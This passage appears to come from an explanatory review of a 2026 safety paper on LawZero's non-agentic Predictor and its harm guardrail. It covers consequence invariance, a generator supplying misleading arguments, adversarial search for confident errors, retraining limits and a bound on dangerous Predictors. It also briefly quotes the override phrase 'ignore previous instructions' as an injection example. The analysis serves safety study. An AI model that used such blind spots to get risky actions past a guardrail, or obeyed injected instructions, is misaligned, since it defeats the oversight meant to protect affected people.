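The 2026 safety paper also defines consequence invariance formally. If future outcomes are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answer to a question and its relabelled version. In one example, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's published forecast affects the odds. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so any pull to the right at position 3 must come with an equal pull to the left at −3. A Predictor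 that steered the number towards 5 would break this rule, because it would pull right at both positions. The rule still allows steering towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero where it is.

Bengio and colleagues prove that P_n has this property. They require the training process to have it too, but acknowledge that this is hard to certify from a model's behaviour.

The protection against cycling comes from the fixed target, not from consequence invariance, which does not stop a generator inside the training loop from working against the Predictor.

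### Does only the Predictor need to be neutral?

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the estimator judges them fairly. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover supplies a proof and a limited but trustworthy verifier checks it. For example, a prover might claim that 8,633 is not prime and offer the factors 89 and 97. The verifier only has to multiply them, so a dishonest prover can't get a wrong pair accepted.

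But if the prover offers no factors, the verifier can't conclude that the number is prime. Similarly, a guardrail shouldn't allow an action just because nobody has proposed a danger. The comparison fits better if the system blocks an action until the generator supplies a convincing argument that the action is safe. However, that would create an incentive for the generator to find bad arguments that the Predictor accepts.

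Missing proposals would not matter if the Predictor were perfect. Its direct answer in the hospital example would be 0.054, and by the law of total probability, averaging over any set of statements would give the same number. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". In the 2024 search, by contrast, a missing hypothesis can lower the reported harm even if every score is correct.

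A collapsed Explainer is still dangerous when the Predictor is imperfect. In the earlier example, the direct answer was 0.01, and the guardrail would have allowed the deletion if the Explainer had not mentioned live files. Collapse also means that the Predictor trains less on statements the Explainer rarely proposes.

Two of the paper's rules help with this. First, if a record shows that somebody claimed something, the Explainer must propose that the claim itself is true. An email warning that the billing system still reads the folder would lead to the right question, but this rule doesn't help with a danger that nobody has written about. The second rule sets a minimum weight for harm queries as a whole, so a rare danger can still get very little training. If harm queries make up 5 percent of training and one in 10,000 of them concerns links to a patient database, only one training query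 in 200,000 covers that danger.

### Searching for the Predictor's errors

The paper's accuracy claims also allow for rare but serious mistakes. It calls a Predictor cautious if confident errors become vanishingly rare as training continues. One kind of confident error is giving a statement a probability below ρ/2 when the correct value is above ρ, for a chosen level ρ. With ρ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.01 for a harm whose correct probability is 0.054 is such an error.

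"Rare" here means rare among the questions asked in deployment. If one question in a million leads to a confident error, a user who asks 100 typical questions has about a 0.01 percent chance of seeing one. A generator that can try five million questions would find about five. Optimizing against the Predictor could therefore expose errors that ordinary use almost never reveals, as optimizing against a fixed reward model does.

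Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover adversarial queries, though they expect the design to be somewhat resistant to them. For example, a text containing "ignore previous instructions" enters the system as a record that someone wrote those words, not as an instruction to the Predictor. They also argue that a misleading explanation would make the Predictor's probabilities contradict one another, which the loss penalizes. That penalty would catch some errors, but not harm scores that are consistently too low.

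### What retraining does the design allow?

The paper requires that nobody select the data adversarially, that is, choose observations so that the resulting posterior will cause a particular effect when people use it. Preventing such attacks is outside the paper's scope. This requirement is an obstacle to the obvious response, which is to train the Predictor on the errors that a generator finds.

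This requirement allows some training on attacks. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss such training directly, but their rules apply differently to different kinds of retraining.

| Change | Does the design allow it? |
|---|---|
| Train longer on queries where Q is far from P_n, with the same data | Probably, if the choice of queries does not depend on what the answers would cause |
| Add new measurements, such as the result of deleting files on a copied server | Yes, in a larger dataset for the next training run |
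| Add a judge's harm labels as facts | No, they would enter only as records of what the judge said |
| Choose the checkpoint that caused the fewest incidents after release | No |

The change in the first row is hard to make because nobody can compute P_n exactly for realistic questions. Engineers could look for contradictions between the Predictor's answers, but a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

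New measurements can also mislead if engineers keep only the interesting ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 trial deletions cause harm. If the engineers record all 10 but only 40 of the harmless ones, harm appears in 20 percent of the records but only 1 percent of the trials. The framework can handle this in principle, because it includes variables that indicate which observations entered the dataset. The Predictor would have to learn that the engineers were more likely to keep harmful cases, so the engineers should document how they chose which cases to keep.

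Repeating this over many runs would let the Predictor adapt to the generator's discoveries. The target would stay fixed within each run but change between runs as the dataset grew. If the engineers kept all the old data and recorded new cases fairly, those changes would reflect new evidence.

### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. P_n determines how large that increase is. The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar losses and states that, at every training step,

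P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The proof applies both limits to each band and adds up the results, so the theorem's strength depends on how good the case is for small values of C and R.

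Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They consider a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 wrong judgements about each of them. If 1 percent of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 mistakes is 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration.

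Deleting the hospital folder takes only one wrong judgement, so the same reasoning gives 1 percent. The paper excludes such cases by covering only harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. Mistakes can also share a cause. A Predictor that has forgotten that backups can fail may make thousands of related misjudgements, and then the share could be close to 1 percent even for a harm that requires all of them. Forgetting and collapse tend to produce such shared errors, so the theorem, which mainly addresses hidden goals, gives little protection against the failures of co-training.

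| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| P_n is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C · R | Proved, assuming a finite C exists |
| C and R are small | Argued, but nobody can compute either directly |
| Q approaches P_n on the questions asked in deployment | Assumed |
| A guardrail that used P_n itself would be safe enough | Assumed |
| An algorithm for contextualization | Left for later work |
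| Tests of each component at increasing scale | Planned |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, calls the chance of a dangerous result "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. One of those conditions, that C and R are small, remains a conjecture.

### Criticism of the harm bound

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticizes the 2024 harm bound. The note is a weak source, because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, but its main argument can be checked against the 2024 paper. The bound requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered and to have a prior above zero. According to the note, confirming this for an open-ended system would mean confirming that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to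 solve.

LawZero does not appear to have replied, but the 2026 paper contains a partial answer. Its prior gives a probability above zero to every causal model that someone could express in language, mathematics or code, so the true model would be included if it can be expressed in any of these ways.

Including so many models makes the bound harder to use. If each extra bit in a model's description halves its prior, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 10^−30. For a 90 percent guarantee, the 2024 bound for non-i.i.d. data would then require α below about 10^−31. The guardrail would have to account for almost every imaginable danger, including the ventilator story, and would block nearly everything. The 2026 paper avoids this by measuring safety relative to P_n, but it leaves open whether P_n covers the relevant dangers.

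The essay by Fornasiere and colleagues says that ordinary language models "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding", but the note presents this as LawZero's concession about its own system. The concern is still reasonable, since the 2026 paper says that a system built around the Predictor may act as an agent and leaves the safety of such systems to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

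### Evidence so far

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor or Explainer by late 2026. The only experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of the models' internal activations or added noise to them, and the models could often identify which sentence was affected. This result is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is being trained, but not to how two models behave when they learn together. The page omits the 2026 safety paper, so it may omit other work too.

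As first experiments, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective, although the full design starts from random weights. They also suggest checking whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay the same when the wording changes. To test for collapse or forgetting, researchers would also have to train the Explainer and Predictor together and compare them with a Predictor trained on a fixed set of proposals.

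Larger experiments may follow. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that LawZero would spend part of the C$300 million on the computing power it says it needs to do its research at scale.
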